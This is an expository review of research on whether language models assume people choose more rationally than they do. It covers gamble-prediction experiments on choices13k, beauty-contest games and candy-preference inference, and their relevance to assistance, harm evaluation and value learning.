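# How language models' assumptions about human rationality affect AI assistance, harmlessness evaluation and value learning

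## How an AI system's picture of human choice affects what it does

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in how to respond to people. To respond well, they need some picture of how people make decisions. This picture forms during training without anyone writing it down. Researchers study it indirectly by asking a model what somebody will do, or why somebody did something, and comparing the answers with data from real people. In this picture, people may be more careful or more consistent than they really are. A system that relies on it could then give advice that nobody follows, judge a response safe when somebody will misuse it, or treat a person's mistake as evidence of what they want.

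### Three accounts of how people choose

Suppose somebody offers you a choice between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $45, with nothing otherwise. The expected value of an option is its average payoff, calculated by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results. The gamble's expected value is 0.8 × $45 + 0.2 × $0 = $36, so over many rounds a person who took it would average about $6 more per round than one who took the $30. When the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman put this choice to people, 78% took the $30.

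Economists long worked with a model of a perfectly rational agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, such an agent has complete information about the options, foresees their consequences and can solve any optimization problem needed to find the best one. The best option is the one with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how much the person values an outcome. If utility is measured in dollars, the agent takes the gamble every time. If each extra dollar matters less than the one before, the sure $30 can have the higher expected utility, and the 78% who chose it may not have made a mistake. Engineers like this theory because, once they have the utilities, they can use it to make a prediction in any new situation. Ho and Griffiths (2021) acknowledge this advantage in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*,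 a review for people who design robots and control systems, but add that the assumption of human rationality is false.

A common repair is to add noise. Under noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, people choose better options more often but not always. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the usual formula for the probability of a choice c:

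P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

Here E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice, and β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If utility is measured in dollars, the earlier gamble is $6 better than the sure thing. With β at 0, the person is equally likely to choose either. The chance of taking the gamble is about 65% when β is 0.1 and above 99% when β is 1, and the person approaches perfect rationality as β grows without limit. People make mistakes under this model, but they make large ones less often than small ones, and they are more likely to pick the better option whenever β is above 0.

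The formula cannot fit some patterns of choice, whatever utilities it is given. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) asked 156 money managers to choose between bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. One option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $25,000 if the change was less than 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was above 35. The certain payment was preferred by 68% of the managers. They then chose between the same options with the payment for a change below 30 points removed from both. Only 23% preferred the option that paid $25,000 for any change of 30 points or more. Removing the same payment from both options leaves the difference in their expected utilities unchanged, and the formula depends only on that difference, so it predicts the same percentages in both problems at any β.

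Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky first published in 1979, describes patterns of this kind. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight than equal gains. They also give small probabilities too much weight and moderate or large ones too little. They therefore tend to avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss unlikely, and to seek it when a gain is unlikely or a loss likely, which is how the same person can buy both insurance and a lottery ticket. The findings have held up fairly well. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) repeated the original study with 4,098 people in 19 countries and reproduced 94% of the items, with somewhat weaker effects. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2024 meta-analysis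 with a mean of 1.97.

Bounded rationality is the broader idea that people decide within limits of time, attention, memory and effort. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s. He pointed out that working out a perfect game of chess would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe, and saw no reason to expect everyday problems to be any easier. His alternative was satisficing: look through the options until one is good enough, then stop. A driver who takes the first tolerable parking space does this. The driver will sometimes miss a better space, but always one further along, so the error has a direction, and random noise has none. (Some researchers go further and treat such shortcuts as the best use of a limited mind, a view called resource rationality.)

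### Forward and inverse models

A forward model predicts what a person will choose, given their goals and beliefs. An inverse model infers the goals, beliefs or values behind a choice. People routinely use both. In an example from Ho and Griffiths, someone wants a burger, believes there is a burger joint down the street, and walks there. An onlooker who knows what the person wants and believes can predict the walk, and one who sees only the walk can guess what the person wants and believes.

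The guess needs the forward model as an ingredient. Say there is a burger place next to an office and a noodle bar ten minutes away, and a colleague walks to the noodle bar. You start with no idea which food she prefers. Your forward model is that 90% of noodle lovers would make that walk and 10% of burger lovers would, perhaps for a change. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(values | choice) = P(choice | values) × P(values) / P(choice)

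The chance that she prefers noodles is 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5), or 90%. If the burger place opened last week and half the office has not noticed, those people all go to the noodle bar because it is the only place they know. Then 95% of noodle lovers and 55% of burger lovers go there, and seeing her do so implies only a 63% chance that she prefers noodles. The estimate falls because the forward model changed, even though her tastes and her choice are the same.

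Researchers call a model of human choice misspecified when it differs from how people really choose. An inverse model built on a misspecified forward model inherits the error, which is hard to notice because the output is still a plausible statement about someone's preferences.

### Choosing, role-playing and predicting

An experimenter can ask a language model to choose for itself in the $30 gamble, to choose while playing a person, or to predict what somebody else will choose. Studies often fail to distinguish these tasks. Only the prediction is a forward model in the strict sense. A chess coach who never blunders may know exactly where a beginner will blunder. Similarly, a model's own good choices are weak evidence about how it expects other people to choose.

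Much of the literature concerns what models choose for themselves. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), for example, all the models beat human players at the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game in which players learn by trial which of four decks pay off. A model's own choices are an unreliable guide to its picture of human choice, even when they resemble people's. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. The average model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium version when the prompt framed the purchase as a pleasure as when it framed it as a practical errand, and people shift in the same direction. The paper tests a theory that attributes the human shift to attention, with people who are buying for pleasure caring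 more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and framing showed both changes, so in most cases the models arrived at similar choices in some other way.

In the standard method for role-playing, which *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) sets out, researchers describe a person or group to the model, present a situation, then ask their questions. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) covers models that stood in for the participants in laboratory experiments on business decisions, where on average they looked more rational than the human participants had. One forecasting task in that paper shows how this description can mislead. Participants decided how far to adjust a forecast after a surprising new figure, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it. For a stable series the right answer was 0; people adjusted by 0.59 and GPT-4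 by 0.16. For an unstable series the right answer was 0.94; people adjusted by 0.89 and GPT-4 by 0.33. GPT-4 adjusted less than people in both cases, which looks rational for the stable series but is clearly an error for the unstable one.

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) tested whether two OpenAI models could predict real participants' choices between lotteries from their age, gender, education and income. Both models predicted more caution than the participants had shown. This inaccurate picture of people doesn't clearly amount to assuming they are too rational, since a cautious person often gives up expected value.

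The wording of prompts can mix predicting people's choices with choosing as a study participant. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025), models acted as "experimental subjects" and made their own choices, which the researchers pooled to predict people's choices. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) also has prediction in its title, but its prompts tell the model that it is a study participant, and the strongest version says it is a human participant who is prone to bias. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) raises the further question of whom a model represents when it answers as a subject. A hundred near-identical answers are not a problem if the model represents one person, but they are a serious problem if each answer is supposed to be a random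 draw from the population.

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) were more careful than most. They used separate prompts to ask which of two gambling machines a person would choose, what share of people would choose each, and which machine "you" would choose. They meant the last prompt to make the model act as a human participant, but its text never mentions a human, so it is hard to tell whether the answers are role-play or the model's own choices.

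### Three uses that depend on the picture

To help someone, an assistant has to work out what they want, which requests rarely spell out. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith reject "naive instruction-following" in favor of care for people's "deep interests and intentions". Suppose a woman asks an assistant to renew her health insurance. For three years she has picked the plan with the highest premium and the lowest deductible, though she seldom sees a doctor. If the assistant assumes she weighed those choices carefully, it will infer that she dreads large bills and renew the plan. If it allows that she may never have compared the plans, it will first show her what each would cost. This inverse step, from what she did to what she wants, depends on the assistant's picture of human choice. The assistant also needs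 a forward model, which predicts what she will do, when it decides how to advise her, because a savings plan that she will drop within a week is not much help.

Harmlessness evaluation means judging whether a response would hurt the user or others, and one way to judge is to predict what people would do with it. Suppose someone with a toothache asks how many painkillers are safe to take. The response gives the correct daily limit and mentions in its last line that many cold remedies contain the same drug. A simulated user who reads to the end and adds up the doses comes to no harm, but a tired person in pain may stop at the limit and miss the warning. The verdict therefore depends on the forward model, which predicts what the reader does next. An evaluation with too sensible a simulated reader will pass responses it should fail, while one with a reckless reader will fail answers that most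 people could use safely.

Value learning is the inference of what a person or group values from their choices, ratings, corrections or words. Designers often build an assumption about human choice into the method. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from observed behavior, and reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgments of its responses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that both treat people as approximately maximizing a reward, most commonly through the noisy formula above. They add that many recommender systems show users whatever they are most likely to engage with, on the assumption that users find this most rewarding. A man might watch short videos until two in the morning and regret it at breakfast. A system that assumes noisy rationality counts each further video as evidence that he values the videos, and because it treats his errors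 as random, another month of the same habit only strengthens that conclusion. The assumption enters this inference through the term P(choice | values) in Bayes' rule.

Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng, Joshua Peterson, Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths posted a paper on this question in June 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They motivate the work by describing the ability to predict and interpret people's behavior as a "precursor" to giving assistance, simulating whether a response is helpful or harmless, and learning what individuals value. Their experiments measured that ability with gambles and a puzzle about other people's taste in candy. Models that reasoned in writing before answering took people to be far more rational than people really are. None of the experiments involved advising people, judging responses for harm or acting on learned values, and Liu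 and colleagues caution that their abstract tasks "do not guarantee generalization to real-world contexts".

So in 2024, the link from a wrong picture of human choice to a bad outcome was a reasonable inference, but one that can fail. An assistant that misreads the insurance choices does no damage if it asks the woman before it renews. A model that predicts choices between gambles badly may still correctly predict that people in pain skip the last line.

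## Experiments on how language models predict human choices

Liu and colleagues used choices13k to test how well language models predict people. This dataset contains 13,006 problems in which participants chose between two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each, and the dataset gives the share of answers that went to each gamble. Liu and colleagues dropped the problems that hid the probabilities or gave no feedback, which left 9,831. The dataset's size is an advantage because a model is less likely to have memorized thousands of obscure gambles than a dozen famous puzzles from psychology textbooks and the usual human answers to them.

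### Predicting choices between gambles

The experiments tested five models that were current in early 2024. In the main task, the models predicted which of two gambling machines a person would choose, based on a prompt that listed each machine's payoffs and probabilities. One version of the prompt told the model to answer A or B with no explanation (zero-shot prompting), and the other told it to think step by step first (chain-of-thought prompting).

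Liu and colleagues then compared the predictions with people's choices and with the rule of always picking the gamble with the higher expected value. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means that two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Model | Match with people, immediate answer | Match with people, chain of thought | Match with expected value, immediate answer | Match with expected value, chain of thought |
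|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.58 | – | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's choices correlated at 0.48 with the expected-value rule. With chain of thought, every model's predictions correlated more strongly with the rule, and GPT-4o's were almost indistinguishable from it.

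The squared errors published beside these correlations also show the gap. When two sets of answers consist only of As and Bs, the mean squared error is the share of problems on which they disagree. GPT-4o's predictions disagreed with the expected-value rule on 2.8% of problems. The figure for people is 25.8%, and the arithmetic fits only if this counts the problems in which the majority picked the gamble with the lower expected value. GPT-4o must therefore have predicted the less popular gamble in at least 23% of the problems.

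Chain of thought pushed the predictions toward expected value and also slightly improved their match with people's choices, which was possible because the immediate answers matched neither well. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 models of choice from psychology and economics to GPT-4 Turbo's immediate answers. Simple rules of thumb, such as avoiding the gamble with the worst possible outcome, fitted badly. Expected utility fitted better, which suggests that GPT-4 Turbo treated each extra dollar as mattering less than the one before. Prospect theory barely improved the fit, because its best-fitting version took probabilities nearly at face value, which people do not do.

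The best fit came from a mixture of two ways of handling probabilities. GPT-4 Turbo seemed to take them at face value in most cases, and to ignore them and weight every outcome equally in a minority. In a choice between $20 for certain and a 1% chance of $100, the gamble's expected value is $1, but someone who ignored the probabilities would average $100 and $0, value the gamble at $50, and take it. When the same mixture is fitted to people, one part takes probabilities at face value and the other distorts them along an S-shaped curve rather than ignoring them.

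Liu and colleagues suggest that training text makes models overestimate how rational people are, because editors remove mistakes and bad reasoning from books and news articles. The jump between the two kinds of prompt suggests a more direct cause. A model with room to write can calculate both expected values, and it then seems to assume that the person has done the same calculation.

One variation shows that GPT-4o could produce a different picture. Liu and colleagues asked it to make the same predictions for people of various ages and both sexes, and then for a monkey. With chain of thought, its predictions for people had correlations of 0.96 to 0.97 with expected value, whatever the person's age or sex, and 0.53 to 0.55 with real human choices. For the monkey, the correlation with expected value fell to 0.87 and the correlation with human choices rose to 0.63. Random errors would have made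 the match with people worse. The mistakes that GPT-4o expected from a monkey must therefore have resembled the ones people make. (This did not happen with immediate answers, where the monkey predictions matched people slightly less well.)

### How far the prompts explain the result

All the main prompts describe a chooser who acts "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". This rules out someone who takes $30 over an 80% chance of $45 because they would hate to leave with nothing. It also gives a model that reasons step by step good grounds to calculate expected values. Liu and colleagues report no version without this wording, so their results don't show how much of the 0.94 it accounts for.

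The payment rule causes a smaller problem. According to the prompt, the participant receives 10% of the reward as a bonus, or nothing if the reward is negative. If one machine pays $5 for certain and the other pays or loses $40 with equal chances, the certain $5 has the higher expected value, since the gamble averages zero. But the $5 brings a bonus of only $0.50, while the gamble brings $4 half the time, or $2 on average, so a participant who wanted to take home as much money as possible should gamble. If the real participants played under the same rule, some of their departures from expected value were good decisions.

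Another possible objection is that the main task asks for one answer about one person, so identical answers don't show that a model expects everyone to choose the same way. If 60% of people would choose machine A, a forecaster who knows that percentage will still guess A for each individual. The chain-of-thought answers hardly varied. After repeated runs gave the same answer in a trial on 1,000 problems, Liu and colleagues recorded only one answer per problem. For GPT-4 Turbo, chain of thought raised the correlation with people's choices but also raised the squared error from 0.137 to 0.160, partly because an answer of A counts as a prediction that 100% of people choose A.

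The objection does not explain why the models' predictions follow expected value so closely. A forecaster who always named the majority's choice would have predicted the option with the lower expected value in about 26% of problems, but GPT-4o did so in fewer than 3%.

The second task addresses the objection more directly because the models had to estimate what percentage of people would choose each machine. With chain of thought, GPT-4o's correlation with expected value fell from 0.94 to 0.85. Its predicted majority still followed expected value in about 93% of problems, and its correlation with people was 0.58, slightly lower than before. Its squared error of 0.128 means it typically missed by about 36 percentage points. Judging by the other published figures, answering "50%" to every problem would typically have missed by about 22 points. GPT-4o therefore predicted far more agreement among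 people than there was, even when it could give any percentage split.

A model can give lopsided percentages without assuming that people are rational. GPT-4 Turbo's immediate estimates were overconfident, with an even larger squared error of 0.195, but their correlation with expected value was only 0.34. Llama 3 8B's estimates had correlations of about 0.2 with both people's choices and expected value even when it reasoned first, so the task may have been too hard for it.

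The third task asked, ambiguously, which machine "you" would choose, and the answers were almost the same as the predictions of somebody else's choices. With chain of thought, GPT-4o's answers had a correlation of 0.93 with expected value and 0.61 with people's choices. The similarity between the tasks is what one would expect if the models worked out the better option and gave that answer regardless of whom the prompt mentioned.

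Liu and colleagues did not test how well people predict the same choices, but they cite earlier experiments in which people also predicted that others would be closer to risk-neutral than they really were. (A risk-neutral person cares only about the average payoff.) People underestimated both how inclined others were to gamble and how cautious others were. So the models may be exaggerating a mistake that people make too, but we can't tell whose mistake is larger without human forecasts for these 9,831 problems.

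I find the direction of the main result convincing despite these problems.

Its size is less certain, because the stated goal may have caused part of it, and the 2024 models were much weaker than their successors.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

If written reasoning pushes a model toward expected value, models specially trained in reasoning should move further toward it. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested this in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* by giving the same choices to 20 models and 360 people in the United States. The models were asked to choose for themselves, not to predict what anyone else would choose.

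The experiment used three pairs of gambles:

- a 33% chance of $100, or a 34% chance of $96
- an 80% chance of $5,000, or $3,500 for certain
- a 10% chance of $7, or a 20% chance of $4

Each pair also appeared as a choice between losses. The researchers swapped the order of the options, asked for different kinds of explanation, and sometimes replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. These variations produced 324 questions, and each model answered each question ten times.

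The three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with an agent that always maximizes expected value. The four that Ge and colleagues call conversational models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were all below 0.5. None of the seven matched people closely. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, at 0.42, and the reasoning models were further from people than the conversational ones.

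Training seems to explain the split. The researchers compared two versions of the same open models, such as Qwen2.5-7B and its mathematical variant, and the version trained in mathematical reasoning consistently behaved more like the expected-value maximizer. For the Olmo 3 models, they also looked at intermediate stages of training. The difference was already there after the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, and later stages changed little.

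People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the expected-value maximizer's, compared with 0.48 in choices13k. Ge and colleagues attribute the low figure to their choice of gambles, which resemble classic problems that bring out departures from expected value, so it does not mean that the 360 participants were unusually irrational. Three pairs are enough to show that two kinds of model behave differently, but far too few to measure how much either kind differs from people in general.

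The conversational models also differed from people in some ways. Their choices changed a great deal when the two options were swapped or when the same amounts were described as losses instead of gains. People's choices changed much less, as did those of the reasoning models. When the lists of past payoffs replaced the stated probabilities, people moved toward expected value, while the commercial models moved away from it, and the conversational ones moved a long way.

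GPT-5.1's near-perfect gambling does not show what choices it expects people to make. The models' choices and predictions were correlated in Liu and colleagues' data, but those models were older, and Ge and colleagues did not ask their models to predict people's choices.

### Guessing what other players will do

Playing some games well requires predicting what other people will do. In a guessing game called the beauty contest, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, often two-thirds. Suppose three players pick 50, 33 and 22. The average is 35 and two-thirds of it is about 23.3, so the player who picked 22 wins. That player may have reasoned that a careless opponent would pick 50, that a more careful one would therefore pick 33, and that 22 would beat both. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0, which everyone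 would pick if all the players were perfectly rational and knew that the others were too. Real players rarely reason that far, so picking 0 usually loses.

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had five models from 2024 play the game under conditions copied from earlier experiments with people. The prompt described the opponents and told the model that it belonged to the same group, with the same skills and education. This is role-playing, but it also involves implicit prediction, because a sensible number depends on what the opponents will pick. Each model played each version 50 times.

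The table shows four versions with about 18 players. The "winning number" is the required fraction of the human average, so it is roughly the best reply to the people in the original experiment.

| Opponents and fraction | Human average | Winning number | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 16.9 | 14.7 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 42.1 |
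| Undergraduates, 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 21.2 | 18.0 | 17.8 | 9.8 | 35.7 |
| First-year students, 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 23.7 | 22.6 | 22.8 | 13.5 | 41.8 |
| Game theory conference, 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 37.8 |

Every model except Llama picked lower numbers than people did, and Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models overestimate their opponents' sophistication. The low numbers are clearly wrong as role-playing, since a model playing an undergraduate should pick about what undergraduates pick, but they look much better as predictions. Against students, GPT-4o's average was closer to the winning number than the students' own average was. In two of the three student games it was slightly too high, which suggests that GPT-4o underestimated the students' sophistication. The overestimate is clear only for the game theorists, because all four models played as if these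 opponents would reason almost all the way to 0, and they did not.

The description of the opponents also mattered a lot. In another version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices averaged 7 against people with high scores on a test of careful thinking and 42 against people with low scores. People with high scores do pick lower numbers, so the model adjusted in the right direction. As with GPT-4o's monkey, the model could assume different kinds of decision-maker, and the prompt determined which kind it assumed.

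The two-player version is a good test of whether the models were rational themselves. With only two players, the lower number always wins. If one picks 30 and the other 10, the average is 20, two-thirds of that is 13.3, and 10 is closer. Picking 0 therefore never loses, so a player doesn't need to predict what the opponent will do. Yet GPT-4o averaged 24 against a first-year student and 15 against someone from an academic conference, and none of the other models reliably picked 0. The models had learned to reason about opponents, and did so even in a game where the opponent's choice doesn't matter. Many people also fail to pick 0.

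Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, compared how models and people predict the outcome of a whole game. They invented variations on tic-tac-toe, such as one on a 10 × 10 board where a player needs seven in a row. For each of 121 games, models and people estimated how likely the first player was to win, and how likely a draw was, if both sides played "reasonably". More than 450 people took part, and none of them played the games before giving their estimates.

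OpenAI's o3 came closer than its predecessors to both human estimates and the result of perfect play. GPT-5 came closer still to perfect play but agreed less with people than o3 did. Across the 78 games whose perfect-play result the researchers could estimate, people's estimates explained 62% of the variation in those results (R² = 0.62), compared with 71% for o3's and 82% for GPT-5's.

The researchers also replaced "reasonably" with "optimally" in the prompt. The estimates from o3 moved toward perfect play, so it had been treating the two words differently. GPT-5's estimates stayed about as close to perfect play as before, which suggests that it had assumed near-perfect play all along. This is the best sign that the pattern Liu and colleagues found persisted in a later model, but it is indirect, because Collins and colleagues compared the models with people's estimates, not with games people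 had played. If beginners misjudge how beginners play, a model's estimates could differ from theirs and still be accurate.

### Human-like choices and other errors

In other experiments, models answered more like humans as they improved. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put 16 classic questions to 12 models from 2023 and 2024, 100 times each. The models answered as participants, so the experiment measures how they choose rather than how they predict human choices. Six questions concerned preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten concerned beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely.

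One preference question has two parts. In the first, you have just received $1,000 and must choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you have just received $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both parts, the sure option leaves you with $1,500, and the gamble leaves you with an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people still take the sure option in the first part and gamble in the second, as prospect theory predicts. Bini and colleagues counted that pair of answers as human-like and taking the sure option both times as rational.

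On preferences, the largest recent models often answered as people do. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six questions and Claude 3 Opus to four, while the older Claude 2 did so for only one. On beliefs, Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly rational on all ten questions, compared with two for its predecessor. Newer generations were significantly more human-like on preferences and more rational on beliefs. Larger models were also significantly more rational on beliefs, but size alone did not make preferences significantly more human-like.

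These results seem to contradict those from choices13k, where the more capable models were closer to expected value. The questions may explain part of the difference, because they are among the most famous in psychology and a larger model may have better memorized how people answer them. The format may matter too. Bini and colleagues asked for a choice, a confidence rating and an explanation together, with the choice listed first, so the models may have chosen before writing any reasoning. Finally, none of the 12 models was a reasoning model. The reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested gave consistent answers about gains and losses, so the trend toward human-like preferences may have ended or reversed once developers began training models to reason.

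In another of their tasks, the models saw a graph of a series in which each value was a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a random shock, and then predicted the next values. People tend to overestimate that fraction, and so did the smaller models. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro got it about right when predicting one step ahead. But when the researchers told these three models what kind of process had generated the series, which should have helped, the models began to overestimate the fraction too. The same information makes no difference to people's predictions.

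Small details can sway even recent models' shopping choices. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, 12 models bought more premium products when details made a purchase sound like a pleasure, even though the products and prices stayed the same. Telling a model that the shopper had earned a small reward and deserved a treat raised purchases of the premium version by 248%, compared with calling it an ordinary purchase. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised them by 36%. The experiment did not give people the same choices, so it cannot show whether the models reacted more strongly than people would. Ge and colleagues did compare models with people, and found that the conversational models they tested were more sensitive than people to whether a choice involved gains or losses.

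Larger models were not reliably harder to sway in the shopping experiment, and chain of thought sometimes made the effect stronger. With gambles, by contrast, reasoning made models steadier. A model can multiply and add the numbers in a gamble, but it has no such numbers for working out how many dollars better fruit in a jar of jam is worth. It has to base its answer on something else, and a remark about deserving a treat may be the only information available.

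## Experiments on what language models infer from human choices

Liu and colleagues also tested models on the inverse problem of drawing inferences from a choice someone has already made. They took the task from *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017), which gave each of 85 students a stack of 47 cards. For 43 of the students, each card showed a fictional person's choice between bags of candy, and the chosen bag always contained a candy called X. These students ranked the choices from the weakest to the strongest sign that the person liked X. The other 42 students saw sets of electric shocks instead and judged how well each person tolerated shock X.

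Each candy appeared only as a colored rectangle, so the students had to rely on what was in the chosen and rejected bags. Someone who takes a bag with X and three other candies over a bag with one candy may simply want more candy, but someone who takes X alone over a bag of four candies probably likes X a lot.

### Why giving up more candy means more

The formula for noisy rationality can quantify this intuition. Suppose each candy is equally likely to be worth 1 or 2 to the chooser, a bag is worth the sum of its candies' values, and β is 1. Before the choice, there is a 50% chance that X is worth 2.

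If the person takes X over one other candy, A, the chance that they value X at 2 rather than 1 rises from 50% to 62%. People who value X at 2 would make this choice about 62% of the time, and people who value it at 1 would make it about 38% of the time, so Bayes' rule gives 0.62 × 0.5 / (0.62 × 0.5 + 0.38 × 0.5) = 0.62.

If the person takes X over a bag of four candies, the chance that they value X at 2 rather than 1 rises to 72%. Hardly anyone would make this choice, but it is strong evidence because people who value X at 2 would make it about 2.8% of the time, compared with 1.1% for people who value it at 1.

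Now suppose the items are shocks, worth −1 if mild and −2 if painful. If someone takes X over A, there is still a 62% chance that X is mild for them. But almost everyone would take X alone over four shocks, whether they find X mild (99%) or painful (97%), so that choice leaves the chance that X is mild close to 50%.

The students' rankings changed in the same direction. On a scale from 1 (weakest sign) to 47 (strongest), the average position with candies rose from 30.5 for "X over A" to 44.4 for "X over four others", the highest of any card. With shocks, it fell from 29.9 to 23.5. Strictly applying the formula would put the shock version of "X over four others" lower still, level with the cards on which the person had only one option and so made no real choice. The students placed those cards between 4 and 8 on average.

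Jern and colleagues compared the rankings with two rational inference models. Both assume the person is noisily rational and apply Bayes' rule. The absolute-utility model ranks the choices by the best estimate of how much the person values X, and the relative-utility model by the probability that the person values X more than any other item. For candies, the two models give nearly the same order.

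The absolute-utility and relative-utility models can disagree about shocks. Suppose Ann accepts shocks X and A together to avoid shock B, while Ben has to pick one of X, A and B and picks X. Ann probably finds X quite bearable, since she took a second shock along with it, so her choice is stronger evidence of tolerance for X under the absolute-utility model. Ben's choice is stronger evidence under the relative-utility model, because X is probably the least painful of the three for him, even if he finds them all very painful, whereas Ann may find A just as bearable as X.

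For candies, the students' average ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with both models. For shocks, the correlations were 0.90 with the absolute-utility model and 0.93 with the relative-utility model, and the students agreed less with one another. For 21 of the 39 students whose shock rankings stayed in the analysis, one simple feature of the choices predicted the ranking better than the absolute-utility model did. The ten features that Jern and colleagues considered included the number of shocks accepted, so some of the students may have been counting shocks rather than reasoning about what the person could tolerate.

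### Language models on the same task

GPT-4 Turbo could not rank 47 choices at once, so Liu and colleagues had each model compare them two at a time. Each ranking took 1,081 comparisons and ordered the choices by how many they won. They repeated this 43 times for candies and 42 times for shocks, to match the number of students, but only five times for Claude 3 Opus because of the cost. The table gives the correlations when the models used chain of thought.

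| Ranking by | Candies: match with people | Candies: absolute utility | Candies: relative utility | Shocks: match with people | Shocks: absolute utility | Shocks: relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
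| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| People | – | 0.98 | 0.98 | – | 0.90 | 0.93 |

GPT-4o ranked the candy choices almost exactly as the students had. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models assume rationality when interpreting people's choices, as they do when predicting them. But the students' rankings were closer to both rational models than any language model's were (last row of the table), so the language models did not interpret choices more rationally than people do on this task. The gap was small for candies and large for shocks, where GPT-4o reached at most 0.74 and the students 0.93.

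When GPT-4o answered immediately, without written reasoning, its match with people fell sharply, to 0.65 for candies and 0.51 for shocks. In this condition, its candy rankings were closer to those of a cruder rule that ranks choices by how surprising they are (0.77) than to those of either rational model (about 0.6). Surprise is a poor guide in some cases. If all four bags contain X, a person choosing at random would take any given bag only a quarter of the time, but the choice gives no evidence about whether the person likes X.

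Chain of thought had moved the language models' predictions about gambles much closer to expected value but only a little closer to people's real choices. In the candy experiment, it moved their inferences much closer to both people's inferences and the rational models', because those two were nearly the same.

### What people expect of one another

Liu and colleagues explain this by an older finding in psychology that people expect others to choose more rationally than they really do. They cite the candy experiment, which supports only part of this finding. The students' inferences fit a model of a mostly rational chooser, but the choosers were fictional, so the experiment can't show whether the students overestimated how rational they were.

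People also don't expect others to choose perfectly. In another experiment by Jern and colleagues, 30 participants compared pairs of choices that would be equally informative if people always took the best option. For example, one person might pick the same candy several times and another only once. Someone who always took the best option would pick the same candy every time, so the repetition would add no information. But the participants took it as stronger evidence of a liking, which makes sense if a single choice could be a fluke.

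As mentioned earlier, people tend to predict that others will be closer to risk-neutral than they really are, and this is better evidence of a mistake. Faro and Rottenstreich (2006) found this tendency in four studies, reported in *Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others' Preferences Under Risk*, and attribute it partly to emotion. Hope and fear influence decisions about risk, and someone predicting another person's decision doesn't fully feel them.

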